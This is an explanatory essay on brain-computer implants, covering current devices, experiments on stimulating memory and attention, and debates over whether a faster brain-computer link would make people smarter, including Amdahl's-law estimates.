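Synchron, a US company, makes an implant that doesn't require opening the skull. Doctors pass its Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, up through the jugular vein into a large vein next to the motor cortex. A lead runs back down to a receiver under the skin below the collarbone, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians. Four people with severe paralysis used the Stentrode at home for everyday digital tasks during up to 12 months of follow-up, according to *Technological Advances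 and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices*. The method can only reach brain areas next to a suitable vein, and unlike the N1, 16 electrodes behind a vein wall can't pick out single neurons.

Precision Neuroscience makes a film with 1,024 electrodes that sits on the surface of the brain. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for surgeons to map brain activity for up to 30 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Faces New FDA-Approved Rival In Precision Neuroscience*. The clearance lets the company sell the film as a temporary surgical tool, but a permanent implant would need its own approval.

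Researchers in China have also tested surface electrodes, which don't penetrate the brain. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* describes a 12-day test in which one participant controlled a cursor at up to 4.15 bits per second on a grid with 255 targets. That is higher than any of the 2017 Stanford scores, although it was the best day of a short experiment.

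Paradromics, another US company, is trying to get more information out of the brain rather than make the surgery less invasive. In Paradromics' *Clinical Study*, it claims more than 200 bits per second for its fully implanted device, the Connexus. That would be about twenty times Nick's score, but it comes from a benchmark of how much information the hardware could collect, not how fast a patient can communicate with it. Paradromics is right, though, that delay also matters. Two devices can produce the same number of words a minute while one responds almost at once and the other lags by seconds, which can ruin a conversation.

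### Writing pictures to the brain

The most ambitious attempts to write to the brain aim to restore sight. Neuralink's Blindsight would bypass the eyes by converting camera images into patterns of stimulation in the visual cortex. According to a company engineer whose results appear in *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, stimulation made monkeys look towards a nonexistent target in more than two-thirds of trials. The monkeys probably saw something in roughly the right place, but recognising a face is much harder than seeing a spot of light, because it would take many spots in a stable arrangement.

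Musk has said that the first version of Blindsight will have low resolution, like early Atari graphics, but later versions could surpass natural sight. As of May 2026, Neuralink expected its first Blindsight patient by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* (2026).

Prima, an implant that sits in the eye rather than the brain, has got much further. In July 2026 the European Union approved it for people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Surgeons place the chip under the retina, and a camera on a pair of glasses sends it the scene as near-infrared light, which the chip turns into electrical signals. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that patients have read books with the implant, and that one finished a 300-page novel. Max Hodak, who runs the company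 behind Prima, compared the view to looking through a straw.

Prima's task is easier than Blindsight's because Prima sends its signals to the remaining healthy part of the visual system, which processes them as usual. A device in the cortex, like Blindsight, has to do some of that processing itself. Vinge had likewise expected that creating new paths into the brain would be much harder than using existing ones.

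### Surgical risk and durability

Opening the skull and putting electrodes into the brain can cause bleeding, infection or seizures. The safety record so far is good, but it covers few people. Neuralink's trials had produced no serious adverse events among 21 participants by January 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. Even if the true rate of serious harm were 13%, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in a group that size. Synchron's four patients also had no serious adverse events related to the device, but four people are too few to rule out even a very high risk.

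BrainGate, the US research programme that includes Harrell, has collected more than 12,000 days of implant data, or about 33 years of use across many participants. The trials select their patients carefully. Neuralink's speech trial excludes people with a moderate or high risk of surgical complications, or with poorly controlled epilepsy or diabetes. Its results may therefore be better than ordinary patients would get, although healthy volunteers could probably pass the same checks.

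Implants seem to hold up well over roughly the first two years. More than 90% of the electrodes in each of Harrell's arrays were still detecting spikes over 19 months after surgery, and most of the arrays showed similar patterns of activity throughout. Arbaugh was still using his N1 after two years, despite the lost threads.

A healthy 25-year-old would need either an implant that lasts for decades or repeated operations. Even an implant that never failed would go out of date. Vance points out that Arbaugh, as the first recipient, was by definition getting the worst implant Neuralink would ever make. Replacing an N1 means more brain surgery, though Neuralink is working on a less invasive operation in which the threads go straight through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain.

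### From patients to healthy people

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved the start of LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial gathers the evidence a regulator needs to decide whether a device can be sold. LINK will measure how well people with ALS can control digital devices, focusing on independence in daily life, and will also assess long-term safety and reliability, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

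The approval does not let Neuralink sell the implant, and the company has not announced the trial's size or length (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, 2026). Participants must have little or no use of their hands and a reliable carer, and should expect to commit about 24 months (unwire.hk, *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦*, 2026). Once Neuralink applies to sell the device, the FDA's review could take another 12 to 18 months. If the first operations happen early in 2027 and the FDA wants the full 24 months of results, patients with ALS could not buy an N1 before 2030.

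That is also the year by which Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, hopes to have implanted a device in a healthy person. Neuralink has fallen behind its past schedules, which is a reason to doubt this one. It told investors in 2023 that it planned 11 implants in 2024 and 27 in 2025, but it carried out 3 and 16, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a table kept by enthusiasts. It planned to reach a total of 117 by the end of 2026. In its November announcement, Neuralink gave the number of participants as "30+", up from 21 in January. Musk had promised high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery for that year.

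A healthy volunteer could receive an N1 in a trial, so Seo's goal doesn't require the device to be on sale. But the FDA would have to accept the risks of brain surgery for someone with no illness to treat. Without an implant, Harrell could communicate at only 6 or 7 words a minute. A healthy volunteer can already talk at around 140 words a minute and use a mouse about as fast as Neuralink's best users move a cursor, so today's implants would offer little except hands-free control. The case for operating on healthy people therefore depends on abilities the N1 has not shown, such as improving memory or thinking.

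## Has an implant ever improved memory or thinking?

Implants have improved memory in several experiments, usually by a modest amount and in patients rather than healthy people. Electrical stimulation has helped people with epilepsy recognise pictures and recall words, and helped a few people with brain injuries work faster on a test of attention. In other experiments, stimulating some of the same brain areas made memory worse. No experiment has shown that an implant improves general reasoning.

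Most of the evidence comes from people with epilepsy that drugs don't control. To find where the seizures start, surgeons place electrodes in several parts of the brain and leave them there for days or weeks. During that time, some patients volunteer for memory tests while researchers pass small currents through the electrodes. Nobody has brain surgery just for the experiment, but doctors choose where the electrodes go, and researchers get only a few sessions with each patient.

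### Opposite results from the same region

The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is essential for forming new memories of events. It receives much of its input through the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. In *Memory Enhancement and Deep-Brain Stimulation of the Entorhinal Area*, Suthana, Haneef and colleagues (2012) had seven patients learn destinations in virtual environments, and stimulated their brains during half of the learning trials. Stimulating the entorhinal cortex improved the patients' memory of the destinations, but stimulating the hippocampus did not.

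Four years later, Jacobs and colleagues (2016) got the opposite result in *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*. They stimulated at 50 pulses a second while patients learned locations or words. Memory got worse on both tasks, whichever area they stimulated. In a follow-up, *Electrical Stimulation in Hippocampus and Entorhinal Cortex Impairs Spatial and Temporal Memory*, Goyal, Miller and colleagues (2018) found that stimulated patients had particular trouble remembering items far from the boundaries of a space.

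The exact position of the electrodes may explain part of the disagreement. Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons, and white matter contains the long fibres that connect brain regions. A current in grey matter can make many neighbouring cells fire together, regardless of what they were doing before, which could easily disrupt a memory as it forms. A current in white matter travels along the fibres to the places that normally receive their signals. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists six studies in which stimulating the hippocampus or the tissue around it impaired memory, and three in which stimulating the fornix, a bundle of fibres leading out of the hippocampus, improved it.

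A later paper, *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity*, weakly supports this explanation. Thirteen patients looked at portraits of strangers. On half of the trials, a wire a tenth of a millimetre thick stimulated the entorhinal area just before the portrait appeared. This improved memory when the wire was in white matter but not when it was in grey matter. The paper's reviewers thought this difference might partly explain why Suthana and Jacobs got opposite results, but they pointed out that only two patients had received grey-matter stimulation.

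*Direct Stimulation of Human Hippocampus During Verbal Associative Encoding Enhances Subsequent Memory* (Jun, Kim and Chung, 2019) found that stimulating the hippocampus itself helped patients remember pairs of words, so electrode position can't explain everything. The task and the pattern of pulses probably matter too, and Suthana's result could be partly due to chance because the study had only seven patients.

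### Replaying the patient's own signals

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried to imitate the hippocampus's own signals instead of stimulating it with a steady pulse. Signals in the hippocampus pass from area CA3 to area CA1. The researchers recorded neurons in both areas while patients did a picture-memory task, then used the correct trials to build a model that predicts CA1 firing from CA3 firing. In a later session, while the patient looked at a new picture, the system recorded CA3 activity and stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model predicted.

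*Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Beck, 2018) describes a test of this "memory prosthesis" in eight patients. Their scores rose by 37% with simple images after a short delay, and by 35% with photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. These are relative gains, so a rise from 60% correct to 82% would count as 37%. Random pulses did not help and sometimes lowered scores, so the benefit didn't come just from adding current.

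*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) then reported on 24 stimulated patients from the same pool. With the original model, five patients with impaired memory went from 54.9% correct to 73.1%, and six with normal memory went from 77.1% to 88.2%. The researchers concluded that the method helps most when memory is already impaired. That is true of the gain in percentage points, but stimulation cut mistakes by 40% in the impaired patients and by 48% in those with normal memory.

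That may be the best evidence that an implant can improve a normal memory, but it looks much weaker once the six patients are divided by medical history. The three with no history of head injury improved from 68.6% to 91.8%. The other three, who had suffered serious head injuries but still had normal memory, started at 85.5% and did not improve. The whole gain therefore came from the three who started with fairly low scores, and the group's next paper lists one of them as having a mild memory impairment.

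In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried something more ambitious, which was to strengthen memory for particular content. They gave each patient a fixed pattern of pulses for each of five categories of picture, such as animals or tools. Of the 14 patients, 12 had also been in the 2022 study. The researchers made 67 comparisons, each for one patient and one category. When the pattern matched the picture, memory improved significantly in nine comparisons and got worse in five. When the pattern belonged to a different category, memory improved in seven and got worse in nine.

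The wrong patterns therefore changed memory about as often as the right ones but did more harm, and the researchers accept that their codes were less specific than they intended. Each comparison also used only six or seven pictures with matching stimulation, which gave the tests a statistical power of about 10%, so they would usually miss a real effect. None of the four patients with intact memory and stimulation on both sides of the brain improved in any category.

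The 2022 paper included some results from these category patterns but left out those for pictures of buildings, where stimulation had always made performance worse, so its combined figures probably overstate the method's benefit. The original model is more promising, though an August 2026 review, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, still treats the eight-patient result as a proof of concept.

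### Stimulating only during lapses

In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) tried to detect when the brain was about to fail to store something, and to stimulate it only then. They did not try to reproduce any particular memory.

Twenty-five patients with epilepsy saw lists of 12 nouns, one word at a time. After each list they did some arithmetic, then recalled as many words as they could. Over at least three sessions, software learned to predict from each patient's brain activity whether the patient would later recall a word. In later sessions, whenever the predicted chance of recall was below 50%, the system stimulated the brain for half a second. On comparison lists, the software still made predictions, but the system did not stimulate.

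The software's predictions were only slightly better than guessing. Given one word that a patient would remember and one the patient would forget, it could tell which was which about 61% of the time. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the chance of recalling a word by about 15%. Stimulating other areas had no reliable effect. Without stimulation, these patients recalled about 26% of the words, or about three from a list of twelve. A 15% improvement on every word would therefore add about half a word per list.

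*Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, a later study from the same programme, covered 47 patients and found that stimulating the lateral temporal cortex improved memory only at sites near white matter.

In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 50 patients in the earlier experiments. Recall rose by 12.4% when stimulation followed the software's predictions and by only 0.9% when it came at random times. This suggests that timing matters, but different patients received the two kinds of stimulation, and about half of those in the random group got pulses lasting 4.6 seconds instead of half a second. The result is also not an independent replication, because the patients were not new.

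The most important finding for enhancement is that patients with poor memory gained about 22%, while those with better memory gained 2.8%. "Better" meant recalling more than 30% of the words, or about four out of twelve. The better group's gain is too small to distinguish from zero, since the true effect could be anything from a 4% loss to a 10% gain.

Patients with poorer memory probably benefited more, though part of the difference between the groups may be an illusion. Zhang and colleagues measured each gain against the patient's score on lists without stimulation, so someone who happened to do badly on those lists would seem to have a poor memory that improved a lot. But the same illusion should have appeared with random stimulation, where they found almost no link between starting score and gain.

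### Attention and memory after brain injury

The central thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, helps keep the cortex alert. A serious head injury can leave it underactive, and people may then struggle for years to concentrate. In *Thalamic deep brain stimulation in traumatic brain injury* (2023), Schiff and colleagues implanted stimulators in six people with lasting problems after moderate or severe injuries. The implants were permanent and ran for 12 hours a day during a 90-day treatment period.

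Five people completed the trial. The main test was part B of the trail-making test, in which a person connects numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on) as fast as possible. All five got faster, by between 15% and 52%. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring thinking, but the test mostly measures speed and the ability to switch attention, and people tend to get faster with practice.

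To check that stimulation was responsible, the researchers planned to switch off half of the devices without telling the participants which. Two people refused to risk losing stimulation, according to Stanford Medicine (2023). Of the three who agreed, one had the device turned off, and after three weeks that person was 34% slower on the test. The refusals suggest that the participants valued the treatment, but they also meant that the blinded comparison included only one person without stimulation.

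*Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation* (Choi, Levine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same five people also became better at remembering their own lives. On each trial, a participant saw a cue word and a period of life, and had 15 seconds to recall an event from that period. All five recalled more events during treatment, by an average of 45.9%. One man's increase from 3.5 memories to 7 strongly influences that percentage. The average gain was between four and five memories out of a possible 36.

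There was no sham treatment, so hope and extra effort may explain some of the improvement. Practice is a less likely explanation, because 18 healthy adults who repeated a related memory interview over two and a half months did not get better at it. When four of the patients took that interview, their memories became more specific, mainly because they gave fewer general facts. They did not reliably give more details of the events themselves.

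This kind of stimulation might also help a normal brain. *Selective activation of central thalamic fiber pathway facilitates behavioral performance* reports that it improved task performance in healthy monkeys. But Choi and colleagues describe a macaque study in which thalamic stimulation reversed the decline in attention that comes with fatigue. A device that kept a tired person alert would be useful, though coffee already does some of that. *Neuromodulation to Promote Recovery Following Traumatic Brain Injury*, a July 2026 review, describes the work on brain injury itself as early-stage.

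### Side effects on thinking

Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease has a much longer record, because surgeons have used it for decades to treat tremor and stiffness. Its best-established effect on cognition is a small loss of verbal fluency. After surgeons place electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, the most common target, patients tend to do worse on tests such as naming as many words as possible that begin with a given letter. Some of this loss seems to come from the surgery rather than the current, since it can remain when the stimulator is off. Some patients also become more impulsive, although changes in their medication can make the cause hard to identify.

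These electrodes target movement circuits, so they were unlikely to make anyone smarter, and the results are weak evidence about what a device designed for memory could do. But they show that stimulation for one purpose can affect other parts of a person's thinking. One of Choi's participants had a milder problem of this kind. For a week or two, while doctors were adjusting her settings, she had intense, film-like memories, including the smell of incense at her grandfather's wake. They stopped when the doctors lowered the voltage. The researchers counted the return of her memories as a benefit, but someone trying to concentrate on a proof might not want such memories to appear unprompted.

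### Recovering a deficit and exceeding a norm

Everyone in these human experiments had a brain disorder or injury, and the patients with epilepsy usually took their tests in hospital with electrodes in their brains. Roeder's patients were also on at least a partial dose of anti-seizure drugs. All of this can lower a person's score and leave more room for stimulation to raise it than there would be in a rested, healthy person.

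Even if they worked perfectly, the two most promising designs for epilepsy patients would only make people as good as they already are at their best. Hampson's model learned from trials that the patient got right, and Ezzyat's software learned from words that the patient remembered, so each system is designed to make the brain do more often what it already does when it succeeds.

Always performing at one's best could still be very valuable over a career. A student whose attention never lapsed would learn more from every lecture. Researchers might also get past the limit by using patterns from someone with a better memory, and Roeder and colleagues mention earlier work that transferred memory information between subjects in a limited way. But neither approach would much help a mathematician who is stuck on a proof even on her best days, because the device would have no successful trial to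 copy.

The memory tests also don't measure most of what people mean by intelligence. Remembering a picture for an hour is different from keeping several steps of an argument in mind at once, and Ezzyat's and Hampson's experiments did not test whether patients could reason better. There are also easier ways to remember twelve nouns, such as writing them down or linking them in a story, which would probably add more than half a word to the number recalled.

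### A convincing test in healthy people

To show enhancement, researchers would need to implant electrodes in healthy adults whose test scores were already normal or better. Because surgery is risky, a sensible first step might be to recruit people with spinal injuries whose thinking is unaffected and who are getting a brain implant anyway. They would have to agree to extra electrodes in areas involved in memory or attention.

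Each volunteer would take equivalent tests with the real stimulation, with the same amount of current in a scrambled pattern, and with no current. The order would be random, and neither the volunteers nor the testers would know which condition was in use. The scrambled pattern would control for any sensation the current causes, but the condition without current would also be needed. In Roeder's 2022 study, random pulses lowered the scores of patients with impaired memory from 54.9% to 40.3%, so stimulation that did nothing useful could look good if it were compared only with a scrambled pattern.

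The tests should include unfamiliar reasoning problems and new material to learn, none of which the researchers used to tune the device. An improvement on one kind of word list would show only better memory for word lists. To support a claim about intelligence, the gains would have to appear across several tests and last for months, without losses in other abilities. The implant should not have access to a computer that supplies answers. If it does, the comparison group should get the same computer on an ordinary screen.

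Such a trial could be fairly small. Suppose that stimulation raised scores by five IQ points, and that people's scores in different sessions had a correlation of 0.8. If everyone took the tests both with and without stimulation, about 30 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With separate groups, the trial would need about 280 people in total. A gain of five points would be enhancement, but far short of strong amplification.

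The smaller design works only if the effect fades soon after the device is turned off. The effect may last longer, since Choi's participant with the largest gain in number of memories, from 21 to 34, took her second test with the stimulator off. If it does, the researchers would have to leave long gaps between sessions or recruit the larger number of volunteers.

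## Would a faster link to a computer make people smarter?

An implant could connect the brain to a machine that reasons well, even if it did not improve the brain's own reasoning. Elon Musk's long-term plan for Neuralink is based on this idea. He thinks people already have powerful computers but exchange information with them far too slowly.

A faster link would save some time, but it would make people much smarter only if slow communication is what holds them back. In most mental work, thinking and understanding seem to take longer than communicating. Musk's argument is strongest when a computer does most of the thinking, because communication then takes up a larger share of the time.

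### Musk's bandwidth argument

In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk describes a person as having three layers. The limbic system supplies desires, and the cortex thinks and plans to satisfy them. The third layer, phones and computers, helps the cortex. On this view, anyone with a phone is "already a cyborg". Axios' *Elon Musk* also quotes him on this "digital tertiary layer".

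Musk thinks output is the weak point. He estimates that people send out less than one bit per second averaged over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A token usually carries more than one bit, but his estimate is about right. Someone who speaks 15,000 words a day, at roughly five bits a word, averages 0.87 bits per second.

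That average is a poor guide to whether output holds people back, though. At 160 words a minute, a person can say 15,000 words in about 94 minutes, which leaves more than 22 hours of the day silent. Speaking faster would help only during those 94 minutes.

Musk also worries about what gets lost when a speaker compresses an idea into a few syllables and the listener has to rebuild it from them. He thinks much of the brain's work goes into this compression. Without implants, he says, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI that communicates at terabits per second. He hopes implants will reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within about five years of the interview.

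Musk's past forecasts are a reason for caution about the dates. In 2017 he said healthy people could be getting implants to connect with computers within eight to ten years, according to MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk promises human-to-human telepathy. Don't believe it*. Neuralink's target is now 2030.

The argument for a faster link is stronger than the dates predicted for it. Computers get faster every year but people don't type any faster, so communication takes up a growing share of the time someone spends working with a computer. Eventually a better computer makes hardly any difference without a better link. Kurzweil's forecast of a millionfold gain in intelligence ran into this problem, which Musk proposes to solve. He only has to claim that a person and a computer can do more together when they exchange information faster, not that bandwidth is the same thing as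 intelligence.

Some evidence also suggests that putting a thought into words can damage it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews experiments in which people watched a video and then tried to pick a face out of a lineup. Those who had described the face in words did worse. When 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with the description straight after the video, correct identifications fell by only 4 percentage points. When the description came after a 20-minute wait, 22 laboratories found a drop of 16 points. Xie and Alanwar also point out that people who have lost most of their language through brain damage can still do arithmetic and algebra. Some thinking evidently happens without words, and an implant might in principle pick up part of what words leave out.

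Musk himself points out that having to say something briefly forces people to work out what matters most, which is a good reason to doubt that compression is mere waste. He expects that people with faster links would become more verbose, much as programs grew bloated once memory was cheap, but would prefer the faster link anyway. Writing an argument down can expose a hole in it, however, so people who have experienced this may be less sure that they would prefer the faster link.

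### Bostrom's case against implants

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain implants were unlikely to be widely used as enhancements any time soon. He also thought they were unlikely to lead to superintelligence, according to *SRG 4*, a guide for an online reading group on the book.

Bostrom argued that because brain surgery is dangerous, healthy people would need a large benefit to justify an implant. But they can already get most of the benefits by using a computer with their eyes and hands. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is well adapted to interpreting them. Sending in even more data would do little for thinking or learning, because the brain also has to make sense of it. Nearly all of the brain takes part in that, so improving it would require a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom considered another name for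 artificial general intelligence. Anyone who had built one could run it on a computer outside the body, without surgery.

Bostrom worried about infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive losses like those of some Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants. Neuralink's early safety record looks better, but it covers few people, and the company's electrodes go into a different part of the brain. Musk largely accepts that the surgery is dangerous. He says some risk will always remain, and he would consider implants for healthy people only after thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. But the danger determines only how large the benefit must be to justify surgery. If the operation became as routine as laser eye surgery, a modest benefit might be enough.

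Bostrom's premise about eyes and hands holds for today's devices, since even Neuralink's best users only match people with a mouse. Interfaces that don't require surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured roughly 5 to 6 bits per second for a mouse and less than 0.5 for a headband. But Musk is proposing implants thousands of times faster than any of these, so Bostrom needs his later premises to show that the extra speed would be wasted.

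The figure for the retina comes from *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006). The researchers recorded from guinea pigs' ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Xie and Alanwar explain that recordings from seven types of cell gave an estimate of 875,000 bits per second for the whole guinea pig retina. A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, so scaling up the estimate gives roughly 10 million bits per second, about the speed of an early Ethernet connection. Such estimates are accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

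Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, it is still far more than the around 28 to 45 bits per second that a reader takes from a page. The two figures measure different things, since the signal from the eye includes the exact shape of each letter, the grain of the paper and the shadow of the reader's hand, while the reader needs only the words. But her eyes already deliver much more than she can use, so the speed of the connection into her brain is not what limits her.

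### Where "10 bits per second" comes from

The best support for Bostrom's claim about making sense of data is *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). It compiles nearly a century of measurements of how fast people perceive, remember and act, and concludes that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

Estimates of how fast people produce information include only the differences that matter to a task. When someone copies a manuscript, for example, pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds no information. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

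Finger speed might limit typing, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second.

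The senses collect information far faster than people act on it. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion, over a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. For implants, the optic nerve is a better place to measure, because the retina compresses the signal before it reaches the brain. Zheng and Meister put the nerve's capacity at 100 million bits per second or less. Even by Koch and colleagues' lower estimate, the brain receives about a million times more information than a person uses.

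The figure of about 10 bits per second is a loose summary, since Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 to 50. Speech comes out at 13 bits per second by the typist's method. A study of 17 languages put it at 39, which Zheng and Meister think is too high because it still counts much of the redundancy in speech. Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes high-bandwidth implants, would benefit from a higher number but is willing to work with 10 to 50. He writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a telephone modem from 1959 could carry everything a person decided to do. He also accepts that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster.

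People have a little spare capacity for taking in information. Musk listens to podcasts at up to twice normal speed, and many others do the same. But Zheng and Meister note that speed readers' comprehension suffers when they reach 700 words a minute. This suggests that people could take in information perhaps two or three times faster, but nowhere near a thousand times faster.

Zheng and Meister call the opposite belief the "Musk illusion". They argue that because we could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, we feel as if we could do them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any implant, so he could just use a telephone instead.

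### Objections to the estimate

The main published objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue in a published comment that this unconscious control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

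Angle estimates that describing the posture of just 14 joints, with ten positions each, ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. If an implant could use the brain's fast control of movement, someone might use it to operate a very complicated robot. But this would improve dexterity rather than intelligence. Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

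Unconscious learning is less settled. Zheng and Meister consider whether the brain absorbs much more from the senses than people can report, and answer by citing an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world where edges covered only 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, a fact that takes only about 2 bits to learn. This shows that one change in the brain needed little information, but it is weak evidence about other changes. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that a faster unconscious route is possible, though they have seen no convincing proposal for one.

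Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies. They can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that never gets out, a problem that matters more for implants. Jiang leaves this open but doubts that the stream is orders of magnitude faster, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain pace. Even if the stream exists, an implant would have to distinguish what the user means to say from what she is only considering or holding back. She would have to confirm the message, which takes time.

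Bits per second is also a poor measure of thought. A grandmaster who takes half an hour to find a five-bit chess move produces only 0.003 bits per second, thousands of times less than a typist copying a letter, so a low rate doesn't mean that little thinking is going on. Nor is she held back by how fast she can communicate, since she could announce the move in a second.

High-bandwidth implants can still be useful. Angle points out that a police camera has to photograph a number plate in fine detail to read a few characters. Similarly, an implant may have to record many neurons to recover a few bits of intention reliably. He also argues that people value rich experience for its own sake. Reading about the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it, and a blind person may want sight back even if a spoken description would be more practical.

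### Does a better brain have to be a new one?

The last step of Bostrom's argument is the weakest. Even if nearly all of the brain helps to make sense of data, engineers might not have to upgrade nearly all of it. If one part limits how well the whole brain performs, improving that part could be enough. Pen and paper, for example, reduce the load on memory without changing the rest of the brain.

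Zheng and Meister's findings also suggest that the brain isn't short of neurons. A realistic simulation of simple decision-making needed only 2,000, and a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories used 650,000, about as many as in a few square millimetres of cortex. Yet people have trouble making two decisions at once, and even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, the gap between senses and behaviour would be much less puzzling. He called the reason they can't "a deep mystery".

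So Bostrom may have overestimated how much of the brain an upgrade would have to replace. This helps implant designers little, since nobody has identified which part of the brain limits its speed. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get around the limit.

Bostrom's argument about the metal box is much stronger against implants as a route to superintelligence than against implants as something a person might want. If the aim is to produce superintelligence by any means, a machine that can do everything a brain does doesn't need to be inside someone's head. But a mathematician who wants to understand a proof herself gains nothing from a separate machine that understands it.

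### Slow output and unfamiliar data

Bostrom's figure for the retina is about input, and Musk complains mainly about output. On average, people do read nearly five times as fast as they type. A Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times, while Xie and Alanwar give 238 words a minute as the average reading speed for non-fiction.

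Much of that gap closes if she dictates at 160 words a minute, because she reads only about one and a half times as fast as that. The blindfolded cubers also spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. Zheng and Meister argue that if hands were the main limit, the cubers would spend most of their time turning the cube.

Musk's case is stronger for pictures. People recognise a face in half a second but may take an hour to draw a poor likeness of it. An architect with an implant could send an imagined building straight to a computer, which no keyboard or microphone allows. But the building she imagines may be less complete than she thinks. Zheng and Meister point out that people feel they see sharp detail everywhere, although their vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. If mental images are similar, the image sent to the computer would have gaps that the architect had never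 noticed, and she would still have to design those parts.

Some data also have no natural visual or audible form. Musk suggests that people with visual implants might see in radar, infrared or ultraviolet. But the existing senses can carry some very unfamiliar signals. Xie and Alanwar describe blind people who learned to see using a device that projected a camera's image onto the skin of their backs.

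Data with hundreds of dimensions, such as the activity of thousands of genes in a cell, are harder to display because a screen can show only a few dimensions at a time. An implant might deliver more of them, but the brain would then have to find the pattern, and software can already search for patterns and graph the results. The implant would be worth having only if people could learn to notice things that they would miss with software and a good graph. That may be possible, since experts often develop a feel for their material that they can't explain.

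### How much time could a perfect link save?

Suppose a person spends 6 minutes of an hour-long task typing and reading, and the other 54 thinking. A perfect link would eliminate the 6 minutes but not shorten the thinking, so the person would work 60/54, or about 1.11, times as fast.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If communication takes up a share *p* of the time, and a new link makes it *s* times faster, then

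speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). In the example, *p* is 0.1, so a link ten times faster gives a speed-up of 1.10, and a link a thousand times faster gives 1.11.

| Share of time spent communicating | Link twice as fast | Link ten times as fast | Perfect link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
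| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

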